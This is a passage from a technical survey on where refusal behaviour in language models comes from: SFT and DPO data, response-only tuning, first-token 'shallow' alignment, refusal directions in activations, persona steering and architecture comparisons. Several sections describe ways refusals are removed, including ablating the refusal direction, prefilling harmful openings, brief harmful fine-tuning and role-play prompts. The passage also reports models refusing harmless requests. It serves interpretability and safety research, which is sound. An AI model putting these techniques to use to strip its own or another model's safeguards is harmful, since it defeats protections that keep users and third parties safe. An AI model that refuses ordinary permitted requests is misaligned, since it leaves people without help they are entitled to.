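SFT and DPO used different data as well as different methods, so the rise in the unsafe rate after DPO may come from preference pairs that favour full answers rather than from the DPO loss. The study tested these checkpoints only on harmful requests, so it doesn't show whether DPO also reduced false refusals. If DPO did reduce them, the higher unsafe rate might be a side effect of making the model less prone to refuse. Separating the effects of method and data would require training the same model on the same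 data with different objectives, as in a comparison described in the section on architecture.

The Think branch ended with more unsafe answers than the Instruct branch, by 3.7 percentage points on SORRY-Bench and 5.6 on AILuminate. Again, the branches had different training data, and reasoning before answering may itself have an effect. Latif and colleagues tested the effect of reasoning with Qwen3, where a user can turn it on or off without changing the weights. Turning it on raised unsafe answers from 31.7% to 40.8% in the 1.7-billion-parameter model. In the 8-billion-parameter model, they rose only from 18.3% to 20.0%, which could be chance.

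The RL-Zero models are the best evidence in the table for the reweighting view. All five started from the same weights without SFT, yet their unsafe rates on SORRY-Bench range from 10.3% to 55.7%. As Wang and colleagues' tests showed, the base model could already both refuse and comply, and reinforcement learning could make either more common. It is unclear why training on instruction following helped so much. The Instruct SFT checkpoint's unsafe rate was 3.0%, well below that of any RL-Zero model.

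### Training on responses without requests

SFT on refusals could teach a model two things, which requests are harmful and how to turn them down. An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, separated these with a method they call Response Tuning. They deleted the requests from an SFT dataset and trained base models on the responses alone. The loss is the same as before, except that the response no longer depends on x:

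L(RT) = −Σ log π(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

This training never pairs a request with its answer, but the model still usually responds sensibly when given a request in the usual chat format at test time. Human raters judged 97% of answers from a Llama 3.1 8B model trained this way on Alpaca responses to be acceptable, compared with 99% after normal SFT and about 5% without tuning. The base model could evidently already connect questions with answers and mainly lacked the tendency to answer.

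For the safety test, An and colleagues added 100, 200 or 500 refusals to 1,000 ordinary responses, again without the requests that had prompted them. Each refusal included a reason, such as that the assistant cannot help with a crime. They then measured refusals on four sets of unsafe requests, using Llama 3.1 70B Instruct to judge whether each response was a refusal. The table gives the average refusal rates for the Alpaca data, with normal SFT on paired examples for comparison.

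| Base model | Training | No added refusals | 100 refusals | 500 refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | Paired | 32% | 86% | 92% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Responses only | 42% | 70% | 88% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Paired | 38% | 82% | 91% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Responses only | 39% | 46% | 62% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | Paired | 20% | 85% | 89% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | Responses only | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Paired | 19% | 79% | 90% |
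| Gemma 2 2B | Responses only | 21% | 25% | 45% |

The most striking result came from Gemma 2 9B, which refused 70% of unsafe requests and 16% of harmless requests with similar wording after tuning on 1,100 responses, 100 of them refusals. A model that ignored the request would have refused about 9% of both. The tuning data didn't specify which requests to refuse, so the model must have learned that in pretraining. The text of the refusals helped, because a response that mentions crime fits some requests much better than others, but matching responses to requests still required knowledge the base model already had.

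The other models did worse. Mistral's rate fell from 41% to 29% when the number of refusals rose from 100 to 200, and it reached only 49% with 500. With paired examples, 100 refusals were enough to give all four models rates of 79% or more. Pretraining supplies some of the ability to match refusals with harmful requests, but SFT on paired examples made most of these models much more reliable at it.

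Adding refusals to the training data also led the models to refuse harmless requests. With 500 added refusals, the Gemma 2 9B model trained only on responses refused 32% of the deceptively worded harmless requests. One third of its training responses were refusals, so it did no better on these requests than a model that refused at random at that rate. The paired version refused 28%.

An and colleagues found a similar effect without changing any weights. They gave two base models a prompt containing four example responses, one of them a refusal, without the requests those responses answered. On a test that included unsafe requests, GPT-4 rated the models' outputs about as highly as when the prompt included the example requests. The prompt also contained guidelines against harmful content, so the example refusal may account for only part of the effect.

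### Instruction tuning without refusals

Instruction tuning does not automatically make a model refuse unsafe requests. An and colleagues applied supervised fine-tuning to Mistral 7B v0.3 using three instruction datasets, Alpaca, Dolly and LIMA. Without added refusals in the training data, the model refused 20%, 13% and 25% of the unsafe requests, respectively. With 100 refusals added, the rates were 85%, 87% and 68%. None of these runs used preference tuning.

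*Refuse without Refusal* supports this with a slightly different training mix. It fine-tuned the same Mistral base model on 1,024 ordinary instruction examples and 256 safety examples, again without preference tuning. Depending on how the safety examples were worded, the model complied with between 0% and 8% of the direct harmful requests in two test sets. It complied with more of the HarmBench requests that were designed to get around its training, between 20% and 32%.

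The official Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, by contrast, complied with roughly 70% of the requests in a harmful benchmark. The benchmarks differ, so the percentages are not directly comparable, but the gap is large. The official model follows instructions, so it has clearly had instruction tuning. Mistral AI may have included few refusals in its training, or included them and then weakened their effect at a later stage. Either way, a few hundred safety examples were enough to make the same base model refuse most direct harmful requests.

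These results show that a chat model's high refusal rate reflects the post-training data its developer chose. With different data, a base model that refuses half of harmful requests could become a chat model that refuses almost none.

### Differences in the first few tokens

Training on a few hundred refusals can have a large effect, partly because the first few words of a response mostly determine whether it is a refusal. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B with their chat versions on a benchmark of 330 harmful instructions, to find where in a response aligned and base models differ most.

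The chat models' refusals nearly all began with the same few words. Llama 2 7B Chat began 96.1% of its responses with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and the Gemma chat model began 96.7% with "I am unable". Starting the base models' responses with an apology reduced harmful responses, much as it did for Olmo's base models. With the opening "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful responses fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for the Llama base model and from 85.4% to 1.0% for the Gemma base model.

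To compare the models token by token, the researchers first used a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo to write a harmful answer to each instruction. At each position k in an answer, they then computed

KL(π_aligned(· | x, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁) ‖ π_base(· | x, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁)),

which measures how much the two models disagree about the next token, given the same harmful text up to that point. The disagreement was much larger for the first few tokens than for later ones. Once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model continued it in much the same way as the base model.

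Part of this pattern might appear after any kind of fine-tuning, because two models' predictions tend to agree more as the preceding text gets longer and fewer plausible continuations remain. But Qi and colleagues also tested behaviour by supplying the first tokens of a harmful answer and letting the chat models continue. Harmful responses rose from near zero to over 50% as the supplied text grew longer. A chat model that had learned to avoid harmful content throughout a response should have stopped more often.

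Fine-tuning removed refusals just as quickly. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers, and its rate of harmful responses rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two weight updates and to 87.9% after six. The largest changes were again in the first tokens. If six updates are enough to remove the refusals, the earlier training probably preserved most of the base model's ability to produce harmful answers.

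According to Qi and colleagues, both training methods are likely to teach a model to refuse at the start of a response but not to stop once it has begun a harmful one. People who write SFT examples do not normally begin with instructions for a crime and then refuse halfway through, so the model has no examples of stopping. In RLHF, a model that has learned to open with an apology almost never generates a harmful opening, so it receives almost no reward or penalty for what it would write after one.

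The reweighting formula supports the same conclusion. In the invented example, the probability of every refusal rises by the same factor, so the relative probabilities among refusals stay the same, as do those among all other responses. Training only has to change the probabilities of the tokens that decide whether a response becomes a refusal, which in most chat models come in the first few words. The formula would also make late refusals more likely after a harmful opening, but training rarely reaches such an opening, so it has little chance to make that change.

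Preference tuning can affect later parts of a response if the developer designs it to. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared standard DPO with a version that introduces the training data in stages. Averaged over three models, the measured suppression of unsafe-response tokens between positions 20 and 100 was 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with the staged version. How much of a response refusal training affects therefore depends on the training method, though the usual methods mostly affect the first few tokens.

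The comparison of output probabilities may also understate what the chat models have learned. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reinserted the marker that opens the assistant's turn partway through a response and examined the model's activations at that marker. These activations made harmful and harmless responses easier to tell apart as the response grew longer, while those at ordinary tokens gave a much weaker signal. The chat model may carry information about harm that rarely affects the next word it writes.

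### Preference fine-tuning as a name for the source

Refusals come from earlier stages of training as well as from preference tuning. In Olmo 3, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) accounted for almost all of the reduction in unsafe answers, and direct preference optimization (DPO), a preference-tuning method, partly reversed it. An and colleagues reached refusal rates of around 90% with SFT alone. Some base models already refuse many harmful requests before either kind of tuning.

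The name could still be accurate for some models. If a developer's SFT data contain few refusals and its reward model scores harmful answers very low, preference tuning would produce most of the refusals, and the formula shows how it could raise the refusal rate from 20% to 83%. Some commercial developers may train their models this way, but the detailed evidence here comes from open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters.

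"Post-training" is a safer term for what separates a chat model from its base model. For the open models in these experiments, the evidence supports the more specific claim that reliable refusal depended mostly on whether the tuning data contained refusals, and that SFT was enough to teach refusal.

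## What post-training changes inside the model

A small amount of training can make a base model refuse most harmful requests, or undo most of a chat model's refusals. This suggests that post-training builds on something the base model already has. Refusal rates can't show what that is, since two models could refuse equally often for different internal reasons. Several teams have compared the activations of base and tuned models, and their results appear to conflict. Some found the chat model's refusal signal already present in the base model, while others found that the base model's own signal hardly works after post-training.

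### How to find and test a refusal direction

At each layer and token position, the network's activation is a list of numbers, 4,096 of them in Llama 3.1 8B. Such a list is a vector, with a length and a direction. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi and colleagues found the refusal direction by taking a difference in means:

r = (1/n) Σ h(x) over n harmful requests − (1/m) Σ h(x) over m harmless requests.

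Here h(x) is the activation for request x at one layer and one token position, and n and m were both 128. Each layer and position gives a candidate vector, and the researchers kept the one that worked best on other requests. They searched only the template tokens between the request and the response, where the model has processed the whole request but written nothing yet.

The formula compares harmful requests with harmless ones. For a chat model that refuses nearly all harmful requests and few others, this is almost the same as comparing refused requests with answered ones. But if a base model refuses only some of the harmful requests, its difference in means could reflect harm, topic or tone and have little to do with refusing.

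Researchers therefore have to test whether the vector affects behaviour. In steering by addition, they add it to the activations while the model processes a harmless request:

h′ = h + αr,

where α sets the strength (1 in this study). Chat models then began to refuse ordinary requests. When asked for three benefits of yoga, the chat version of Gemma 7B declined because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

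The opposite test removes the direction from the activations. Across 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, this sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests and led to unsafe answers. The models' normal refusals therefore depend on the direction, which can also cause refusals when added.

To compare directions from two models, researchers use cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖).

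Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. Unrelated vectors with thousands of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular. Two random vectors of 4,096 numbers typically have a cosine about 1/√4096, or 0.016, above or below zero, so a cosine of 0.2 is a weak similarity but far more than chance would produce. The comparison makes sense for a base model and its tuned version because tuning starts from the base model's weights. In two unrelated networks, the same position in a vector could represent different things.

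### The chat model's direction in the base model

Arditi and colleagues gave harmful and harmless instructions to four chat models and their base versions, and measured the cosine similarity between each activation and the chat model's refusal direction. In both the base and chat models, the similarity was high for harmful instructions and low for harmless ones. They concluded that fine-tuning repurposes a representation the base model already has.

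This test used the chat model's direction, not one extracted separately from the base models, and it involved no steering. It shows that base models separate harmful from harmless requests along that direction, but not that the direction makes them refuse.

Kissane and colleagues used 32 pairs of instructions to extract one refusal direction from the base model and another from the chat model, then steered the base model with each. Adding the direction raised the base models' refusal rate on harmful requests from an average of 48% to over 88%, and they began to refuse harmless requests too. In Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, removing the direction eliminated nearly all of the base model's refusals. These two base models evidently had a working refusal direction before post-training, similar enough to the chat model's that the chat model's vector could control their refusals.

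The results for LLaMA 1 7B were less clear. Adding a direction still produced refusals, but with the base model's own direction, the model often said it didn't understand or couldn't help. Removing a direction had little effect on the base model. In Vicuna, its chat version, removing Vicuna's own direction suppressed refusals, but removing the base model's direction did not. Post-training seems to have changed the mechanism more in this pair than in the newer pairs.

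### The base model's direction in the chat model

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, tested transfer the other way, from base models to tuned ones. Their main comparison used three versions of Llama 3.1 8B: the base model, Meta's final Instruct model, and Tulu 3 SFT, which the Allen Institute for AI made by applying supervised fine-tuning to the base model. The base model's refusal direction had a very low cosine similarity with those of both tuned models.

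The researchers then added directions while the models processed 100 harmless requests. The table gives the share of responses that began with a stock refusal phrase.

| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Harmful requests, no steering | Harmless requests, no steering | Harmless requests, own direction added | Harmless requests, base direction added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 21% | 1% | 59% | 59% |
| SFT (Tulu 3) | 99% | 1% | 100% | 85% |
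| Instruct (Meta) | 98% | 0% | 100% | 8% |

The base model refused only 21% of harmful requests, but adding its refusal direction to its activations raised its refusals of harmless requests from 1% to 59%. Adding the same direction to the Instruct model produced refusals only 8% of the time, while the Instruct model's own direction made it refuse every request. Removing the Instruct model's own direction eliminated almost all of its refusals of harmful requests, while removing the base model's direction left nearly all of them in place.

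The SFT model is a large exception. Steering with the base model's direction made it refuse 85% of harmless requests, more than the base model itself refused. Du and colleagues suggest that the SFT model may be more prone to refuse in general, and that the DPO stage in Meta's post-training may have reduced this tendency. But the SFT model refused only 1% of harmless requests without steering, so any such tendency must appear only when the model is steered. A random vector of the same length would be a useful control. If it also produced many refusals, the 85% would indicate that the model is easily disturbed, rather than that the two models share a direction.

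Another problem with the explanation based on DPO is that the two tuned models are not successive stages of one training process. Tulu 3 SFT and Meta's Instruct model come from different developers and were trained on different data, so DPO is only one of many possible causes of the gap between 85% and 8%.

When Du and colleagues added the SFT model's refusal direction to Meta's Instruct model, it refused 98% of harmless requests. Two developers who started from the same base weights thus arrived at directions that both work in the Instruct model. This suggests that post-training didn't build the mechanism from nothing, though similar training examples might also have pushed the two models the same way.

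Results for two other pairs, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, were mixed. Adding the base direction to Gemma's chat model made it refuse 9% of harmless requests, compared with 75% for the chat model's own direction. In Qwen the figures were 27% and 68%. Du and colleagues conclude that neither base direction can successfully control the chat model, but their removal results support this only for Gemma. Removing the base direction from Qwen's chat model eliminated most of its refusals, almost as many as removing the chat model's own direction. Chat-style text in Qwen 1.5's pretraining data might explain this.

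The same study computed a truthfulness direction from the difference in means between true and false statements, and found it very similar in the base and tuned versions of Llama. When identifying true statements in the Instruct model, a classifier built from the base model's direction was within four percentage points of the accuracy of one built from the Instruct model's own direction on all six test sets. The method can therefore find a direction that survives post-training, but the refusal comparison was harder because it also involved different prompt templates and token positions.

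### Why both results can be true

The apparent conflict is partly a matter of geometry. Let u be the chat model's refusal direction, scaled to a length of 1, and let r_base be the base model's difference in means at the same layer and position. Then

u · r_base = (average of u · h over harmful requests) − (average of u · h over harmless requests) = ‖r_base‖ cos θ,

where h is the base model's activation and θ is the angle between the two directions. The middle part is the gap between the base model's harmful and harmless requests along the chat model's direction. This is roughly what Arditi and colleagues measured, although they used cosines, which also depend on the lengths of the activations. The right-hand side contains the cosine that Du and colleagues found to be low.

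The base model can separate the two groups of requests well along the chat model's direction even if r_base, its own difference in means, has a low cosine with that direction. Suppose r_base has a length of 10 and the cosine is 0.2. The group means are then 2 apart along the chat model's direction. If requests usually differ from their group's mean by about 0.5 along this direction, the groups hardly overlap.

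The same numbers could explain why transfer works better in one direction. Suppose that movement along u causes refusals in both models. A chat vector of length 10 moves the activations 10 units along u, but a base vector of the same length moves them only 2. The base vector's other components might reflect the topics or style of the harmful requests, and there is no reason to expect post-training to link those to refusal. Removing the base direction would also leave 96% of the movement along u, because it removes only the overlapping part (0.2² = 0.04).

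Differences in method may have widened the gap. Kissane and colleagues tuned the strength of the vector they added, but Du and colleagues' formula has no multiplier, so a base vector that was too short would have looked ineffective. Vector length can't be the whole explanation, because it doesn't affect removal, and removing the base direction also failed in Llama and Gemma.

Token position may matter more. For Llama 3.1 8B, the most effective base direction came from the fourth-to-last token of the prompt, the SFT direction from the second-to-last and the Instruct direction from the last. Activations at different positions can encode different things, so a low cosine similarity between these directions is weak evidence of what post-training changed at any one position. In Gemma, both directions came from the same layer and the last token, but transfer by addition was still weak.

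Low cosine similarity is also poor evidence that two directions have different functions. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) trained models to have several refusal directions. In the finished models, between four and six directions could each reduce compliance with harmless requests to below 80%. Ordinary chat models aren't trained for this and may have fewer, but the result shows that more than one direction can cause refusals in the same network.

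Post-training probably adds some new, specialised refusal features, which a chat model can have alongside a refusal direction that its base model partly shares. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B with a method that learns a shared dictionary of concepts from both models' activations. The standard version of this method gave misleading results on these models, so the researchers used a modified one. The resulting dictionary included several refusal-related concepts specific to the chat model, each responding to somewhat different requests.

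### Recognising harm and refusing

One way to reconcile these findings is to divide refusal into two steps, recognising that a request is harmful and then refusing it. Recognition here means only that harmful and harmless requests produce reliably different activations. If pretraining teaches recognition and post-training connects it to refusal, base models should show these different activations but not always refuse harmful requests.

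In *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) found good evidence of such a separation. They trained simple classifiers on the activations of base and chat models from five families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. After the first layer, the classifiers could tell malicious from normal requests with nearly 80% accuracy, which rose above 95% a few layers later. They did about as well on the base models as on the chat models.

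However, the classifiers may have relied on differences in style rather than recognising harm, because the malicious requests came from public safety benchmarks, while GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus wrote the normal ones. The classifiers were near chance on the input to the first layer, but this doesn't rule out the problem. They used only the last token, which contains no information about the rest of the request until the model has applied attention.

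*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) supports the same view. It tested seven base models and their instruction-tuned versions on text that people had labelled for five kinds of moral concern. All seven base models separated all five kinds, though the threshold for counting a separation was low. Post-training changed this structure in ways that varied by model family, but did not create it.

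The connection between malicious requests and refusal is harder to find in base models. Zhou and colleagues applied the final output step of Llama 2 7B to its middle layers, to see which words the model would produce if it stopped there. In the chat model, malicious requests led to words with negative associations and normal requests led to positive ones. Later layers turned these into the opening of a refusal or an answer. In the base model, both kinds of request led to much the same formatting words, such as "answer".

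Among seven chat models, those with more consistent words in the middle layers tended to comply with fewer harmful requests. The correlation was −0.52 for plain requests, which could easily be chance with only seven models, and −0.81 for requests designed to get around the models' training.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang et al., 2025) found signals of harmfulness and refusal at different tokens in three chat models. To distinguish the two, the paper examined cases where a model answered a harmful request or refused a harmless one. At the last token of the request, the internal representations of harmful requests that a model had answered still resembled those of other harmful requests. At the last token of the chat template, just before the response, they resembled those of harmless requests. Harmless requests that a model had refused showed the reverse pattern.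 The earlier position therefore seems to encode mainly whether a request is harmful, and the later one whether the model will refuse.

Earlier studies often treated harmfulness and refusal as the same thing inside the model. Zhao and colleagues give several examples, including a 2024 study by Jain and colleagues.

To separate harmfulness from refusal causally, Zhao and colleagues took harmless requests, such as one about how to "kill the lights" in a room, and added a question about whether the request could cause harm. The model tended to answer yes when they steered it along the harmfulness direction, but still answered no when they steered it along the refusal direction. The harmfulness result is more informative, because "no" is both the correct answer and a typical way to begin a refusal.

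They also fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests and found that the representation of harmfulness hardly changed. Du and colleagues describe a similar result for toxicity from a 2024 study by Andrew Lee and colleagues, in which DPO left the vectors that promote toxic text in place and the model learned many small offsets that bypassed them. Both results fit how quickly further training can undo refusals, since changing the connection between a model's representation of harm and its behavior should take less training than relearning what harm is.

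The distinction may also explain some of the low similarity in Llama 3.1 8B. Du and colleagues took the base model's direction from the fourth token from the end of a template that finishes with a line break, the word "Assistant" and a colon. If each of these is one token, the fourth from the end is the last token of the request, where Zhao and colleagues found that chat models represent harmfulness. The Instruct model's direction came from the last token of its template, where Zhao and colleagues found that chat models represent refusal. Du and colleagues may therefore have compared a direction for recognising harm with a direction for refusing.

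Pretraining must teach at least a weak connection between harmful requests and refusal, because base models refuse harmful requests far more often than harmless ones, and the chat model's direction makes them refuse. This rules out a strict version of the two-step account, in which the connection is missing before post-training. Post-training makes the connection stronger and less dependent on the prompt.

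The 8% figure for the Instruct model is harder to explain. Zhao and colleagues found that steering along a chat model's harmfulness direction also causes refusals. If the base model's direction represents harm, adding it to the Instruct model should make harmless requests seem harmful and lead to refusals. It did so in the Tulu SFT model but not in Meta's Instruct model. Perhaps Meta's post-training changed how the model represents harm, or the base vector contained too much unrelated material. To find out, researchers would need to extract both directions at both token positions from a base model and all its later checkpoints. Zhao and colleagues proposed tracking harmfulness through training in this way, but their experiments included no base models.

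### When the direction appears during training

*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) traced the refusal direction through the released checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B, from the base model through SFT and DPO to the final Instruct model. The base model refused few of 60 harmful requests, while every later checkpoint refused nearly all of them. Removing the base model's difference-in-means direction had almost no effect. A direction that controlled refusals was present after SFT and stayed closely aligned with the final model's direction through the remaining stages.

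We would expect this pattern if SFT connects harm to refusal. But a removal test can find a refusal direction only in a model that refuses, so the result doesn't show that the base model lacked one. A better test would be to add the final model's direction to the base model, as Kissane and colleagues did with other model pairs. The model is also small, and the base version of Olmo 3 7B, from the same developer, refused more than half of unsafe requests under a different prompt.

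Removing the direction affected the SFT checkpoint less than the later ones. Du and colleagues found a similar result in the SFT version of Llama 3.1 8B, which still refused most harmful requests after they removed its own direction. Later training may make refusals depend more on a single direction, although the vectors' lengths and alignment changed little after SFT in OLMo. As Labunets points out, the stages differ in data and optimisation as well as in method, so the comparison can't show which of these differences caused the change.

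The study also proposes a reason why one direction can control refusals of so many different requests. Suppose that a training example's refusal begins with the token t. The SFT loss for that token is −log p(t), and a small step that lowers it would change the activation h in the last layer by

Δh = γ (w_t − Σ p(k) w_k),

where γ is the step size, w_k is the vector that the network uses to score token k as the next token, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The first term is the same for every refusal that begins with the same token, whether the request concerns weapons or fraud. If most refusals in the training data begin with "I", most of the updates push the activations in a similar direction.

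Real training changes the weights and affects the activations only indirectly, so Labunets calculated how small weight updates would change the activations in the finished Instruct model. Updates towards refusals moved the activations along the refusal direction, and updates towards other text moved them the opposite way. The main axis of these changes matched the refusal direction only partially, with an average cosine similarity of 0.56 in a middle layer. That is far above chance, but the result describes hypothetical updates to a finished model, not the training that produced it.

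If this explanation is right, refusals that begin in many different ways should spread the updates over more directions, and no single direction should control all the refusals. Labunets measured this spread with stable rank. For the first tokens of a set of refusals, stable rank is 1 divided by the share of refusals that begin with the most common token. It is 1 if every refusal begins with the same token and 16 if the refusals are evenly divided among 16 tokens.

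He then fine-tuned copies of the Instruct model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, varying the number of different first tokens in the refusals from 1 to 16. He compared the copies at the point where each first refused at least 60% of the time. When the first tokens were more varied, the activation changes had a higher stable rank, and removing a single direction reduced refusals less.

The experiment used one small model that could already refuse, and the questions were harmless. Even so, it suggests that the single direction is partly a product of repetitive training data. Chat models' refusals tend to begin with the same few words. Base models learn from text in which people refuse in many different ways, which might be one reason removing the direction did not work on LLaMA 1.

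### Persona and refusal

A model may also compute a refusal signal and still not refuse, depending on the character it is playing. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, extracted a direction for a compliant persona from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct by contrasting prompts that told the model to be compliant with prompts that told it the opposite. Strengthening this direction lowered Llama's refusal rate on 313 harmful requests from 97.4% to 1.6%, and Qwen's from 69.0% to 31.9%. However, the study classed 56.2% of Llama's outputs as degenerate, a category that covers incoherent text and partial leaks of harmful information, rather than as clear answers.

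The persona direction is only weakly opposed to the refusal direction, with a cosine similarity of −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen. Zhong and Li take this to rule out direct cancellation, but a strong enough push along the persona direction would still move the activations somewhat against refusal, so cancellation could account for part of the effect.

Adding the refusal direction at a layer after the persona steering restored some refusals, up to 65.5% in Llama, but adding it at a layer before the steering did not. Zhong and Li conclude that persona affects whether the model expresses a refusal, not whether it computes one.

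The paper's main evidence is that removing the persona direction brought Llama's refusals back to 96.8%. But the direction was removed at the same layer where it had been added, which largely undoes the steering, so the recovery is unsurprising. Removing it two layers later is a more informative test, and refusals still recovered to 85.9% in Llama and 75.7% in Qwen. Removing a random direction at that later layer had almost no effect. The persona direction therefore influences refusals in these two models, but the experiment shows less clearly where in the network this normally happens.

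*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) tested defenses against role-play prompts designed to get harmful answers. These prompts succeeded 81.5% of the time against Falcon-Mamba, a model without attention layers. Suppressing the persona direction alone reduced the success rate only to 79.5%, while strengthening refusal alone reduced it to 38.0%. Doing both reduced it to 17.5%, without adding any refusals of harmless prompts with similarly provocative wording. The combination worked less well in Mistral 7B, where it reduced the success rate from 86.0% to 51.0%.

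Base models may depend on persona even more, because a prompt can give them almost any character. An introduction describing a polite assistant made Pythia 12B refuse far more often. Post-training may work partly by making the assistant the default character, so that a tendency to refuse no longer needs such an introduction. Neither persona study included a base model, so this is a guess.

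## What architecture contributes

Architecture alone can't make a network refuse, because refusing also takes trained weights. An and colleagues showed with Mistral 7B that models with the same architecture can refuse most unsafe requests or few of them, depending on their fine-tuning data.

Architecture could still affect how easily a network learns to refuse and which of its parts refusals depend on. It could also affect how easily a reworded prompt or a small change to the weights breaks those refusals.

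### Separating architecture from pretraining data

Let R(A, D, P) be the refusal rate of a model with architecture A, pretraining data D and post-training data P. The effect of replacing architecture A₁ with A₂ is

R(A₂, D, P) − R(A₁, D, P),

with the same D and P in both terms. To measure it, researchers would have to pretrain both designs from scratch on the same text, post-train them on the same examples and test them with the same prompts. They would also need several runs of each, since two runs of one design can differ by chance.

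It is much cheaper to compare model families that already exist, such as Llama and Gemma, but this measures something else:

R(A₂, D₂, P) − R(A₁, D₁, P) = [R(A₂, D₁, P) − R(A₁, D₁, P)] + [R(A₂, D₂, P) − R(A₂, D₁, P)].

The first bracket is the effect of architecture and the second is the effect of pretraining data. Even with identical post-training data, the researchers observe only their sum. They would need a model with Gemma's design and Llama's pretraining data to separate the effects, and nobody outside the two companies could build one.

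### Three model families with the same fine-tuning data

In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) fine-tuned the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B on the same post-training data, but the models' pretraining data differed. All three are transformers of similar size, with 32, 42 and 36 layers respectively. Gemma has 16 attention heads (units that work in parallel) in each layer, and the other two have 32.

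Each family went through three kinds of training. SFT used 16,000 ordinary prompts and 4,000 from BeaverTails, a safety dataset. Reasoning-augmented SFT used the same 20,000 prompts, but its responses first explained why the request was safe or harmful. The third method, odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO), adds a preference term to the SFT loss:

L(ORPO) = L(SFT) − λ log σ( log[ odds(y₊ | x) / odds(y₋ | x) ] ).

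Here odds(y | x) is π/(1 − π) for a response with probability π, and λ sets the weight of the second term. Unlike DPO, ORPO needs no reference model, but it requires a rejected response for every prompt, so Nguyen and colleagues trained with it on 11,179 BeaverTails prompts instead of the 20,000.

Differences in training data between the methods weaken the paper's claim that the training method, and not just the data, shapes refusals. Reasoning-augmented SFT uses the same loss as SFT but trains on different text, while ORPO differs from SFT in both loss and data. The comparison between model families is cleaner because, for any one method, all three families received the same fine-tuning data.

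The table gives the share of harmful answers to 420 StrongREJECT prompts and the share of false refusals on 250 harmless XSTest requests. The StrongREJECT prompts include plain requests, role-play and encoded text.

| Measure | Model | Base | SFT | SFT with reasoning | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | Llama 3.1 8B | 65.5% | 34.3% | 6.7% | 1.2% |
| Harmful answers | Gemma 2 9B | 72.1% | 31.0% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
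| Harmful answers | Qwen3 8B | 33.3% | 7.4% | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| False refusals | Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0% | 59.6% | 42.8% | 34.4% |
| False refusals | Gemma 2 9B | 0.4% | 36.0% | 0.8% | 31.6% |
| False refusals | Qwen3 8B | 17.2% | 62.4% | 24.0% | 32.0% |

Qwen3 gave far fewer harmful answers than Gemma both before any fine-tuning and after SFT, and SFT divided the odds of a harmful answer by about six in both models. The final gap therefore reflects a difference between the base models, which could come from their architectures or their pretraining data.

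The false-refusal rates after reasoning-augmented SFT are harder to explain by the base models' rates. Llama's base model had fewer false refusals than Qwen3's, yet Llama ended with 42.8% and Qwen3 with 24.0%, while Gemma's rate hardly changed. The families also learned different response formats from these data. Gemma consistently wrote out its reasoning before answering, but Llama often skipped it and so may have lost the benefit of checking whether a request was really harmful.

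With ORPO, the three families had almost the same rate of false refusals, between 31.6% and 34.4%. If one design were simply more prone to refuse, the difference should have appeared there too. But on another benchmark, WildJailbreak, the ORPO version of Gemma gave harmful answers to 3.4% of 2,000 adversarial requests, compared with 21.8% for Llama and 18.8% for Qwen3. How much the family matters therefore depends on the training method and the test.

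ORPO produced low rates of harmful answers, whereas a DPO stage raised Olmo 3's unsafe rate. The preferred responses in Nguyen and colleagues' data were chosen for safety, which fits the suggestion that the content of the preference pairs matters more than whether a developer uses preference tuning.

### Which parts of the network refusals depend on

Besides attention, each layer of a transformer has a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. To find out which of these parts refusals depend on, Nguyen and colleagues used activation patching. They ran a model on a harmful prompt, replaced the activations at one place with those from a harmless prompt, and calculated

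Δ = [s(patched) − s(harmful)] / [s(harmless) − s(harmful)],

where s is the model's score for the most probable refusal token minus its score for the most probable compliant token. Δ is 0 if the replacement changes nothing and 1 if the model then behaves as it does on the harmless prompt. A negative value means that the replaced part had been holding refusals back.

Some patterns varied with the training method. In all three families, SFT and ORPO produced refusal directions that were more similar to each other than to the direction from reasoning-augmented SFT, and refusals after reasoning-augmented SFT depended mainly on MLPs.

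The distribution of effects across components differed between model families. In Llama, the largest effect after SFT came from a single attention head in layer 30, which suppressed refusals (−0.33). After reasoning-augmented SFT, it came from the MLP in layer 31 (+0.90), and after ORPO, several MLPs shared the effect. In Gemma, the effect was spread fairly evenly over all the components tested after SFT and ORPO, with values between 0.24 and 0.47. In Qwen3, MLPs had the largest effects after all three kinds of training. Attention had the most influence after ORPO, but even then the strongest head reached only 0.19, compared with 0.48 for the strongest MLP.

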